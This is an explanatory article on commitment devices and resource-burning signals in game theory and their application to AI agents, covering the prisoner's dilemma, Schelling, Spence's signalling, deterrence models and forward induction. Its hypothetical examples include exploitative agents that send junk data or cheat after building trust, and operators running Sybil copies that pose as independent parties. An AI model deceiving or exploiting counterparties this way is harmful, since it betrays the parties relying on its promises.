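# Costly signals and burnt resources as commitment devices among AI agents

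## What a commitment is, and two ways to pay for one

In game theory, a commitment is an arrangement that removes some of an agent's later options, or changes what they are worth to it, so that the agent will do what it said it would. People and states have long used contracts, deposits and even hostages to commit themselves. Researchers now ask which arrangements could work for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions such as buying goods or negotiating. An agent usually acts for an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and bears most of its gains and losses. If an agent wants others to believe its promise, it can either destroy something of value outright or arrange to lose something only if it breaks its word. These two methods work differently, though they can look similar to an onlooker.

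### A game in which talk does not help

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Payoffs are numbers that are higher for results the player prefers. Suppose two agents, A and B, have agreed to swap datasets. Each can cooperate by sending what it promised or defect by sending junk. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
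|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one unit more whatever B does, so it is A's dominant action. The game is symmetric, so it is B's dominant action too. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

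That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of what every player will do, where each player's strategy maximises its own expected payoff given what the others are predicted to do. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief could not hold. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here because either agent could gain a unit by switching.

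The game is the prisoner's dilemma. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the game's inventors, Flood and Dresher, had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences later, for an audience of psychologists.

The players already know all the payoffs, so better understanding or communication would not get them out of the dilemma, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out. B can announce that it will cooperate, but it would announce that whether or not it intended to.

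### Gaining by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so declaring $16,000 a final offer achieves nothing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $19,000 would have left the buyer $1,000 better off, but with the bet it would leave them $4,000 worse off. The claim "I will not pay more than $16,000" is now true, and the seller can either accept that price or lose the sale.

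Schelling described how the bet can fail. It is useless unless the seller sees and understands it. If the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet not to sell for less than $19,000, there is no sale. The seller can also threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer had instead arranged for the $5,000 to be destroyed, nobody would stand to collect it, so the seller would have no one to buy off.

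Schelling recalled in a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than from the book itself. According to Myerson, the dominant approach in game theory at the time was to assume that players could bind themselves, and Schelling's work helped push theorists such as Reinhard Selten to study what happens when they cannot.

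A commitment that depends on the other party's behaviour is either a threat to harm that party or a promise to reward it or cooperate with it. In both cases, the agent may not want to follow through when the time comes. A driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way has no wish to do it, and a buyer who promises to pay after delivery has a reason to keep the money once the goods arrive. Such a commitment is credible when others believe it because the agent will have either an interest in carrying it out or no choice. The other party can release the agent from a promise, but a threat would be worthless if its target could cancel it.

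Schelling's best illustration of a promise is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but one that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners couldn't make it keep its promises.

In the dataset swap, the outcome depends on the exact terms of the promise. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what B does, B defects and gets 3, while A gets 0. Suppose instead that B sends its data first and A has bound itself to copy whatever B does. B now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments like this one are much more powerful than unconditional ones, though typically much harder to construct.

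### Burning and conditional loss

A might try to bind itself by burning, which means irreversibly destroying some of its own resources, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose A destroys 1 unit before the game begins, in full view of B. The table shows how this changes A's payoffs, alongside two alternatives.

| What A did beforehand | Both cooperate | A defects, B cooperates | A cooperates, B defects | Both defect |
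|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Burned 1 unit | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Arranged to lose 2 units if it defects | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Destroyed its own ability to defect | 2 | impossible | 0 | impossible |

After the burning, defection still gives A one unit more than cooperation, whether B cooperates (2 against 1) or defects (0 against −1). Burning more would not change this, because subtracting the same amount from both sides of 3 > 2 and 1 > 0 preserves the inequalities. A is poorer and has the same incentive to defect. Burning can only convey information. It may reveal A's type, meaning a private fact such as its goals or its willingness to fight, or the move A intends to make, and B may respond to that information. An observable action that is informative because it lowers the actor's payoff is a costly signal. In this version of the game, however, B already knows every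 payoff and knows that defection is dominant, so A has wasted its unit.

A penalty that falls only on defection lowers A's payoff from defecting without changing its payoff from cooperating. With a penalty of 2 units, if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant. Any penalty above 1 would make it so, because A gains 1 by defecting when there is no penalty. A loses nothing if it keeps its word.

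A should still not do this alone, since B would defect and collect 3. If both agents put up 2 units, both cooperate, earn 2 each and get their deposits back. Alternatively, A can let B move first and stake its 2 units on a narrower promise not to defect if B cooperates. A then does best by copying B's move, so this is the conditional commitment described earlier, backed by a deposit.

Destroying an option belongs with the conditional penalty, even though Schelling's image for it was burning one's bridges. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, which has the same effect as an unlimited fine for retreating, whereas burning a month's pay would only make it poorer. Dafoe and colleagues call penalties "soft" devices and the removal of options "hard" ones to mark the difference in strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure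 its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them, calls steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees". Its term "costly signals" is broader than usual and includes measures that change incentives as well as those that convey information.

The distinction is familiar in international relations from Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can "sink costs", for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or "tie hands", by exposing themselves to punishment from their own public if they fail to follow through. Fearon defines sunk costs as those that "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge", which matches the arithmetic above. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with separating signalling from commitment, which earlier writers had often confused. In Fearon's models leaders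 never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's contrast combines two questions, when the cost falls and whether it depends on keeping one's word. A signaller can also pay at once and recover the money by following through, which Quek calls a reducible cost, or take on fixed costs that come due later whether or not it follows through, which Quek calls installment costs. Only the second question matters for the choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If A puts down a deposit of 2 units now and gets it back by cooperating, its payoffs are the same as under a later fine of 2 for defecting.

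Quek also tested how people judge these signals. In December 2017 he had 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatens war over a piece of territory, and asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only the refundable cost raised credibility at 2. These were opinions about imaginary countries, with nothing at stake for the reader, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would act. They also fit the payoff analysis only partly. People found the threat more credible after a large sunk cost, which is reasonable if they read it as a sign of resolve, but not after a small tied-hands cost, even though that gives X some reason to follow through.

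### What is different about AI agents

Schelling and Fearon had people, firms and states in mind, but some of what they described applies to software almost unchanged. Schelling observed that a negotiator gains strength by sending a representative whose instructions are visible and hard to change, and an AI agent can be such a representative. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) builds on this logic, arguing that others can trust an agent with built-in restrictions to cooperate without knowing anything about its user's preferences. This assumes that they can identify which system they are dealing with and that the user does not interfere with it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a user who dislikes what an agent has committed to do could shut it down.

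Unlike a human negotiator, a software agent can also, in principle, let others read the code that will make its decision. Program equilibrium relies on this possibility, with agents submitting programs that can inspect one another before acting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that this kind of transparency had yet to find practical applications. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä) suggests why it may be difficult. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and reading the full text of such a system falls far short of knowing what it will do. More modest commitments may be easier. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could bind itself to erase confidential information after a negotiation, whereas people cannot forget at will.

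Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent puts up as collateral for good behaviour. This collateral is weaker for AI agents because they are easy to copy. An operator can retire an agent with a bad record and start an identical one under a new name, or run many copies at once that pose as independent parties (a Sybil attack). A ruined reputation then does little harm unless something ties the agent to a lasting identity.

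The law does not give AI agents such a tie by default because, as Chan and colleagues stress, they are not legal entities. In Schelling's terms, they lack the right to be sued and with it much of the power to promise. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which would link an agent or its actions to a person or company that a court can reach. The other obvious remedy is a deposit posted in advance, because the party relying on the promise then doesn't have to find anyone afterwards.

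Software agents have an advantage here. An agent can write a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The other agent can check the terms before relying on them, and the exchange can run at machine speed without a bank or a court. The contract can register that a payment arrived, but it can't observe the wider world unaided, so it would need a reliable outside source to establish whether A's dataset was junk. The money will usually belong to the agent's operator, in which case the deposit influences the agent only to the extent that the agent, or whoever controls it, cares about the operator's losses.

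### How cooperative AI took up the subject

Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 agenda for cooperative AI, the study of how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, centred on four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The commitment devices they listed included reputation, contracts and trusted hardware. They warned that commitment can support threats as well as promises. They also asked whether devices that need several parties' consent, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion, but left the question open.

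Much of the early technical work assumed that agents could commit, typically by running source code that others could examine. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) asked whether that assumption was realistic and turned to blockchains and cryptography, where researchers could study the security of actual commitment devices. Two years later, Chan and colleagues included such devices in the infrastructure that agents will need, alongside identity systems and ways to reverse mistakes. In one of their examples, agents that run AI companies agree not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the others do the same. They also noted that agents might misread what their users want and commit money to the wrong project, or cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

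Hammond and colleagues put the worry more sharply in the same year. They called the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because what makes a promise believable can also make extortion work. They recommended limiting where agents may use commitments and what kinds they may use, and called for early demonstrations of both the risks and the benefits. Experiments on the benefits have begun. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents negotiate enforceable contracts in a game that combines bargaining with navigation, and found that the contracts could produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading.

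## Burning resources to show what kind of agent one is

Burning resources can help an agent only by changing what others believe about it. Observers learn something about the agent from the loss only if other types of agent would not have accepted it. Economists worked out the conditions for this by studying job applicants, and biologists later reached much the same conditions by studying animal displays.

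### A signal has to be expensive for cheats

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard economic account. An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2, regardless of education. Counting money, time and effort, y units of education cost a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2.

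Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II, and pays those workers 2 and everyone else 1. Workers then have no reason to choose any amount except 0 or y*. Group I workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. Group II workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, both groups do what the employer expected, so the employer never sees evidence against that belief. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently, so the action reveals the type.

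Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more productive people. If education cost both groups y, no required level, y*, would separate them, because Group I would skip the education only if y* was above 1 and Group II would get it only if y* was below 1.

Signalling can also leave every worker worse off. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average product, which is 1.5 if the groups are equally large. With y* at 1.5, Group II workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education and Group I workers get 1. But a Group II worker who gave up education while the others kept it would do even worse.

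Spence was thinking of applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI agents that an operator can copy or rename are in a similar position. He also noted that a characteristic may signal one ability but not another if its cost varies only with the first.

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi made the stronger claim that displays such as the peacock's plumage are reliable because they are wasteful, since they burden the male's survival and so demonstrate his quality. Many biologists doubted this idea, which Zahavi called the handicap principle, until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 and presented it as a vindication. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen misinterpreted his own model, which is nearly identical to Spence's. In the model, each increase in display harms low-quality males more, so they display less. Cheating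 has to harm the cheater, but nothing in the equations requires honest males to waste anything or bear any loss.

Penn and Számadó discuss a model by Enquist that shows how free signals can be honest. Two animals compete for a resource, and each can give one of two signals, which in effect mean "strong" and "weak". A weak animal that signals strength scares off other weak animals, but it also ends up fighting strong ones. If those fights do enough damage, the weak animal does better to signal weakness.

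Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the point to a broad class of models. They separated the cost of an honest signal from what the sender would lose by exaggerating, and showed that only the loss from exaggerating affects whether honesty is stable. The cost of an honest signal can be positive, zero or negative. A negative cost means that the signal benefits the sender however the receiver responds.

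Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which senders of high or low quality chose between two meaningless symbols. Receivers saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource, and receivers earned the same amount only if they gave it to a high-quality sender or refused a low-quality one. The experimenters varied whether the more expensive symbol cost high-quality senders 100 forints, cost them nothing or earned them a 100-forint bonus. This made no significant difference, and between 57 and 60 per cent of signals were honest at all three levels.

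They also varied how much more the expensive symbol cost than the alternative. When the two cost the same, 49 per cent of signals were honest. When the expensive one cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more and high-quality senders 200 more, 71 per cent were honest, but receivers still made the right decision only 58 per cent of the time. The finding that the honest sender's cost didn't matter is the weaker of these results, because 100 forints either way was small compared with a prize of 1,200.

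In another condition, the expensive symbol cost both types 1,500 forints more than the cheap one, and receivers did no better than chance. An equal surcharge resembles burning resources, but here it could not separate the types if people calculated correctly, because it exceeded the prize and both types wanted the prize equally.

### Burning costs every type the same

An agent that burns $100 loses $100 whatever its type. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, calls such a signal "non-discriminatory", unlike Spence's education, which costs some types more than others. Burning can therefore separate types only if they differ in how much they value being taken for the better type. If this is worth V_L to the worse type and V_H to the better one, a burn of b separates them when V_L < b < V_H. As a rough parallel, a loud begging call may take the same energy from a hungry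 chick as from a well-fed one, but the hungry chick calls louder because it has more to gain from the food.

Burning can also reveal finer differences. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) added it to Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send. In that model, a sender knows a number t between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action that fits t, but the sender always prefers a somewhat higher one. Because every sender is tempted to exaggerate, free messages can convey at most a rough range for t. If senders can also burn money, there is an equilibrium in which they reveal t exactly, and senders with a higher t burn more.

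In a common version of the model, the sender's type t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's best action is t, the sender's ideal action is t + 0.1, and the sender loses the square of the distance between the actual action and its ideal. Suppose each type burns 0.2t. A sender that exaggerates its type by d gains 0.2d − d² from the change in the receiver's action but burns 0.2d more, so it loses d² overall. Understating by d also loses d², so every type does best by being honest.

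As with Spence's workers, the sender is worse off on average revealing everything than revealing nothing. Its average payoff is −0.11 when it reveals everything, compared with about −0.093 if it burned nothing and the receiver chose the middle action, 0.5.

Austen-Smith and Banks also described how burning and talk could coexist, but Kartik found an error in their main theorem and proved a weaker version. In his version, the types that would have sent the highest free message reveal themselves exactly by burning, while the rest still use free messages. Kartik also proved that burning doesn't make cheap talk informative where it would otherwise be useless, except in knife-edge cases. If the sender has very little to burn, only types near the bottom of the range can reveal themselves exactly. The outcome is then close to that of talk alone, so an agent with a tiny budget can't expect a small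 burn to make its messages believable.

### How much a defender must burn

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that wants to look ready to fight for a prize that a challenger may try to seize. The defender knows whether it values the prize a lot (the high type) or a little (the low type), but the challenger does not. The defender first burns some amount of resources, possibly zero, while the challenger watches. The challenger then attacks or stays away. If it attacks, the defender either fights or gives up the prize.

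In one numerical illustration, the prize is worth 3 to the high type and 0.8 to the low type. A defender who fights wins with probability 0.6 and uses up 1.5 in the war whether or not it wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the high type and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the low type. Giving up the prize is worth 0, so only the high type will fight, regardless of what either type burned earlier.

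The challenger wins a war with probability 0.4, and fighting lowers its payoff by 0.4, so it gains from attacking a defender who is sure to fight only if it values the prize at more than 1. The defender can't see this valuation, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5. A defender known to be the high type therefore deters 40 per cent of challengers, while one known to be the low type deters none.

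Now suppose challengers treat a burn of a certain size as proof of the high type. A low type that makes this burn keeps its prize with probability 0.4 and gives it up otherwise, so the pretence is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A burn of 0.32 cancels that gain. (This assumes that the defender can burn any amount, whereas the illustration uses steps of 0.1.)

Once challengers recognise the high type, it keeps its prize without a fight with probability 0.4 and has to fight for it with probability 0.6. This is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.38 on average. If it burned nothing, every challenger would attack and it would get 0.3.

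| | Burns 0.32 and passes for the high type | Burns nothing and passes for the low type |
|---|---|---|
| **High type** | 1.38 − 0.32 = 1.06 | 0.30 |
| **Low type** | 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 | 0 |

The high type gains 0.76 by burning. The low type would gain nothing by burning and is assumed to stay honest when indifferent, though a burn slightly above 0.32 would make honesty strictly better for it. The high type would burn up to 1.08 to be recognized, so any burn between 0.32 and 1.08 could separate the two. Sawada and colleagues arrive at the smallest such burn by placing standard restrictions on how challengers may interpret an unexpected burn and selecting the equilibrium that is best for the defender.

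Even the smallest burn that reveals the defender's type can use up most of the benefit of revealing it. Suppose challengers initially believe that the defender is the high type with probability 0.8. If neither type burned anything, about 25 per cent of challengers would stay away, and the defender's average payoff across both types would be 0.81. Revealing its type would improve deterrence enough to raise that average by about 0.29, but the high type would have to burn 0.32, which lowers the average by 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256.

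### Choosing the rule before learning the type

Sawada and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this expense. The defender commits to a rule for what each type will burn before it learns its own type, and the challenger sees the rule. The defender can still fight or back down. The approach comes from *Signaling With Commitment* (2023), by Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, which treats the sender's rule as an experiment whose result the receiver observes.

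Under such a rule, the low type can't imitate the high type because the rule determines what each type does. The burn therefore only has to be visible, not large enough to discourage imitation. If the smallest possible burn is 0.1, a rule that makes the high type burn 0.1 and the low type burn nothing reveals the agent's type just as well as a voluntary burn of 0.32.

The challenger also learns which type it faces under the opposite rule, where the low type burns 0.1 and the high type burns nothing. To burn less on average, the defender should choose the rule under which the rarer type burns. When the probability of the high type is above one half, the low type should therefore burn, and burning signals weakness. The table compares the options when that probability is 0.8.

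| Arrangement | Expected burn | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: high type burns 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 | 0.848 |
| Rule: high type burns 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 1.024 |
| Rule: low type burns 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1.084 |

Requiring the low type to burn resources wastes less than a tenth as much as burning without a rule. The chance of war is 0.48 in all three cases, because war happens only when a high type meets a challenger it cannot deter. Penalties for backing down, which the same paper analyses, work better than any of these arrangements if the defender can make them large enough.

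Under the rule that requires the least burning, the low type burns 0.1, reveals its weakness and loses the prize. The defender accepts this because it chooses the rule before knowing which type it will be. For the same reason, it has to make sure it can't change its mind later.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that a law could bind a government in this way. They point to American alert levels, which link the level of threat to planned, costly measures. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because the Soviet Union would read it as a sign. He also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible because the alert was using up so many spare parts.

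Their other suggestion is an automated system that assesses the defender's resolve, looks up the action the rule prescribes and carries it out. An AI agent's operator could publish such a program before anyone knows the agent's type. Other parties could audit the rule, and the program would then burn the required amount without asking the operator's permission.

This would work only if the program had a truthful measure of the type. If an operator could feed it a false valuation, the program would still follow its rule, so an audit of the code alone would not expose the lie. It also matters whether the operator chooses the rule before learning the type. An operator who deploys a purchasing agent for a year of negotiations can do so, because it may not yet know how much each deal will matter. But an agent usually has its goals from the start, and an operator who already knows that its agent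 is untrustworthy has no reason to adopt a rule that would reveal it.

Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if the defender can override the rule, but their numbers can be used to calculate the incentive to do so. Under the rule that burns the least, a low type that blocks its own burn looks exactly like a high type and gets 0.32 instead of −0.1, a gain of 0.42. If low types can always do this, nobody burns anything, challengers learn nothing from the absence of a burn, and the share who stay away falls from 40 per cent to about 25 per cent. If low types manage it half the time and challengers know this, a defender that burns nothing is the high type with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 89 per cent, and deters about 30 per cent of challengers. The rule that makes the high type burn is slightly more robust, because a low type must burn 0.1 to imitate it and so gains only 0.22.

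### Showing cooperative goals

An AI agent might also burn resources to show that it has cooperative goals. This works only if a cooperative agent gains more from being trusted than an exploitative one does. In a single deal, the exploitative agent often gains more.

Suppose that in the dataset swap B sends its data only if it believes A is cooperative, and that A gets 1 if there is no swap. A cooperative A sends real data in return and gets 2, so B's trust is worth 1 to it. An exploitative A sends junk and gets 3, so B's trust is worth 2 to it. The exploiter would burn more than the cooperator to win B's trust, so a burn of any size gives B no reason to believe that A is cooperative.

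A longer relationship can help. Suppose the two agents could swap ten times, and B stops dealing with A as soon as it receives junk. Trust is then worth 10 to a cooperative agent but only 2 to an exploiter that cheats immediately. A burn of more than 2 and less than 10 keeps this exploiter out, and changing names doesn't help it, because it would have to burn again under each new name. But the burn doesn't keep out a patient exploiter that swaps honestly nine times and cheats on the tenth, because that agent gains 11 and so would make any burn that a cooperative agent would make.

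As Spence noticed, a signal may give information about one trait and not another. Burning resources can show that an agent expects to gain a lot from being trusted, but an observer needs other evidence to tell whether the agent expects to gain by cooperating or by cheating later.

### Why a rich agent's burn may say little

The calculations so far assume that losing a unit hurts every agent equally. Suppose instead that losing a unit of money hurts a rich agent only a tenth as much as a poor one. In the deterrence example, these are the largest sums that each kind of defender would burn to pass for the high type:

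| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| **Low type** | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| **High type** | 1.08 | 10.8 |

A challenger that can't tell how rich the defender is has no good threshold to apply. If it accepts a burn of 0.32 as proof, rich low types, which won't fight, will pass. If it insists on 3.2, poor high types, which would fight if attacked, will drop out. A burn of 1 could come from either group.

If the challenger knows how rich the defender is, it can demand more from a richer one. This may be difficult with AI agents, because others often can't see the operator's wealth, and an operator who refunds the agent's losses makes burning free for the agent. A rule fixed in advance avoids the problem if nobody can override it, because the burn then only has to be visible. Sawada and colleagues conclude that under such a rule the ability to commit matters, and being able to burn larger sums adds nothing.

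Observers may also interpret an expense in ways that have little to do with who could afford it. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that bought goods in a market and then went on "first dates", where they could see some of one another's purchases. The agents bid up the prices of luxury goods, and the same happened with status goods the researchers had invented. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and the agents bought fewer status goods. When the researchers held prices fixed, purchases of status goods rose even further, so rising prices were not what made the goods attractive. This is only indirect evidence about burning, because the agents played people with everyday lives and none had to work out whether a rival would fight or keep a promise. But it suggests that language-model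 agents might learn what a burn means from one another's reactions, without calculating which types would have been willing to burn the resources.

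## Burning resources to show what one will do next

Even when everyone knows an agent's goals and payoffs, they may be unsure what it will do, because many games have more than one equilibrium. Burning resources before such a game can show which equilibrium the agent is aiming for. In theory, just having the option to burn resources can show this, even if the agent never uses it.

### A choice between two formats

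The standard example comes from Ben-Porath and Dekel's *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992). To make it concrete, suppose two agents, A and B, keep shared records, and each has to choose format X or Y without seeing the other's choice. The records are useless if the formats differ, but A prefers X and B prefers Y.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
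| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Both using X is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both using Y. Now suppose A can burn 2 units in front of B before they choose. Burning them leaves A with 3 if both use X, −1 if both use Y, and −2 if the formats differ. B's payoffs stay the same.

After burning the 2 units, A still wants to match B's format, but B can now infer which format A plans to use. If A were planning to use Y, burning would leave it with −1 at best, when it could have guaranteed itself at least 0 by keeping the money. So A must be planning to use X, and B should use X too.

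Inferring what a player will do next from the options it has already given up is called forward induction. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced the idea in 1986. In 1989, Eric van Damme published an example about burning money similar to that of Ben-Porath and Dekel, who learned of his only after drafting their own paper.

Players can extend this reasoning by deleting weakly dominated strategies, then deleting any that are weakly dominated among those that remain, and so on. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever the other player does, and better in at least one case.

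| Round | Player | Strategy deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Burn, then use Y | This gives −1 at best, while using Y without burning gives at least 0 |
| 2 | B | Any plan to use Y after a burn | If A burns, it will use X, so B gets 0 from Y and 1 from X |
| 3 | A | Don't burn, then use Y | This gives 1 at best, while burning and using X now gives a certain 3 |
| 4 | B | Any plan to use Y if A doesn't burn | A will use X here too, so B again gets 0 from Y and 1 from X |
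| 5 | A | Burn, then use X | This gives 3, while using X without burning now gives 5 |

In the end A burns nothing, both agents use X, and A gets 5. A could have secured 3 by burning, so when it keeps its money, B concludes that A expects more than 3, which only format X could give it.

The possible burn must be large enough that A would never burn and then use Y, but small enough that burning and using X still gives A more than the 1 unit it could get from Y. Any amount between 1 and 4 units meets both requirements.

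### When the option to burn is enough

Ben-Porath and Dekel proved a general version for two-player games in which each player has finitely many actions and only one player, A, can burn resources. A must prefer one outcome to every other, and B's action in that outcome must be B's only best reply to A's action. A must also be able to burn in steps smaller than the gap between its best and second-best payoffs. Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies then leads to A's favourite outcome with nothing burned, provided that a player who deletes any strategies in a round deletes all the ones that are weakly dominated.

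Small steps are needed because a single possible burn may not be enough. In another of their examples, both players get 90 if they choose the first option, 72 if they choose the second and 0 if they fail to match. By choosing at random in the right proportions, A can guarantee itself an average of 40 without burning anything. A burn must therefore be at least 32 to rule out the second option afterwards, since 72 − 32 = 40. But that leaves A with at most 58 from the first option, less than the 72 it might get by burning nothing and choosing the second.

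If A can burn any multiple of 10, the players can work down from larger burns to smaller ones:

| Amount burned | Most A could then get from the second option | What A can already guarantee by other means |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 |

After a burn of 40, A would not choose the second option, because it could have guaranteed itself more. B therefore replies with the first option, so A can guarantee itself 90 − 40 = 50 by burning 40. This means A would not choose the second option after a burn of 30 either. The same argument works at each smaller burn until A can guarantee itself 90 by burning nothing. The whole argument takes eleven rounds of deletion, compared with five in the format game.

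The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma. In the dataset swap, A would most like to send junk while B sends real data, but B's best reply to junk is to send junk too. The option to burn resources can help agents settle on one of several equilibria, but this game has only one.

Even in the format game, A's option to burn mainly benefits A. The two agents get 6 units between them whichever format they share, so the option raises their total only if it prevents a mismatch. Tossing a coin and both following the result would also prevent a mismatch, and would give each agent 3 units on average.

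### When the other player can burn too

Ben-Porath and Dekel noted that both players can usually incur costs, which undermines the inference. Suppose A can burn first and then B can burn, before they choose their formats. Whatever A has burned is gone, so the rest of the game is the original one with only B able to burn. By the argument above, both then use Y and B gets 5. A's earlier burn achieves nothing, and the player who can burn last has the advantage.

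The same problem affects forward induction from other sacrifices. In an example by Kohlberg and Mertens, A can either take a safe payoff of 2 or play a game with the payoffs in the format table. If A gives up the safe payoff, B can infer that A plans to use X, since Y would give A at most 1. But if B can then burn 2 units of its own, repeated deletion leads A to take the safe payoff, so B never has to burn anything to keep A out of the game.

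When both players burn at the same time, they may waste resources and still fail to coordinate, even if they want the same outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel illustrate this with a game in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 6 if they both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Each can first burn 1.5 units. If only one of them could burn, and in small enough steps, both would cooperate. When both can burn, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies doesn't rule out both burning and then playing safe, which leaves each with 4.5. Each might burn expecting the other to hold back and then cooperate, but play safe after seeing that the other has also burned.

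A signal about type doesn't have this weakness. In the deterrence example, a defender who values the prize at 3 will fight for it whatever the challenger burns, because the challenger can't change that valuation. But A can still choose the format after burning, and can make that choice depend on whether B burns in reply. For this reason, Ben-Porath and Dekel concluded that signalling a future action is "at the least, problematic", while signalling a type is often possible.

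If only one party can spend, the same expense can signal both that party's type and what it will do next. In an appendix, Ben-Porath and Dekel modify Spence's job market so that the worker and the firm simultaneously name a wage, in steps of 0.1. If the firm's figure is at least as high as the worker's, the worker gets the wage they asked for. Otherwise there is no job. A less productive worker is worth 1 to the firm, and a more productive worker is worth 2. Under a version of forward induction, the less productive worker gets no education and asks for 0.9, while the more productive worker gets 1 unit of education and asks for 1.9. The firm agrees to both wages. Education reveals the worker's productivity, and the option to buy more of it also gets the worker almost the whole value of the job.

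### What the players must believe about each other

Each round of deletion requires a further assumption about the players' reasoning. Round 1 requires A to avoid a choice that is sure to make it worse off. In round 2, B has to believe that A does so, and in round 3, A has to believe that B believes it. Rounds 4 and 5 each add another layer of belief. An actual burn can therefore influence B after only two rounds, although A needs some confidence in B's reasoning before it will burn anything. The version in which A burns nothing needs all five rounds. The title of Seel and Wichardt's 2012 paper states the difficulty: *How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective*.

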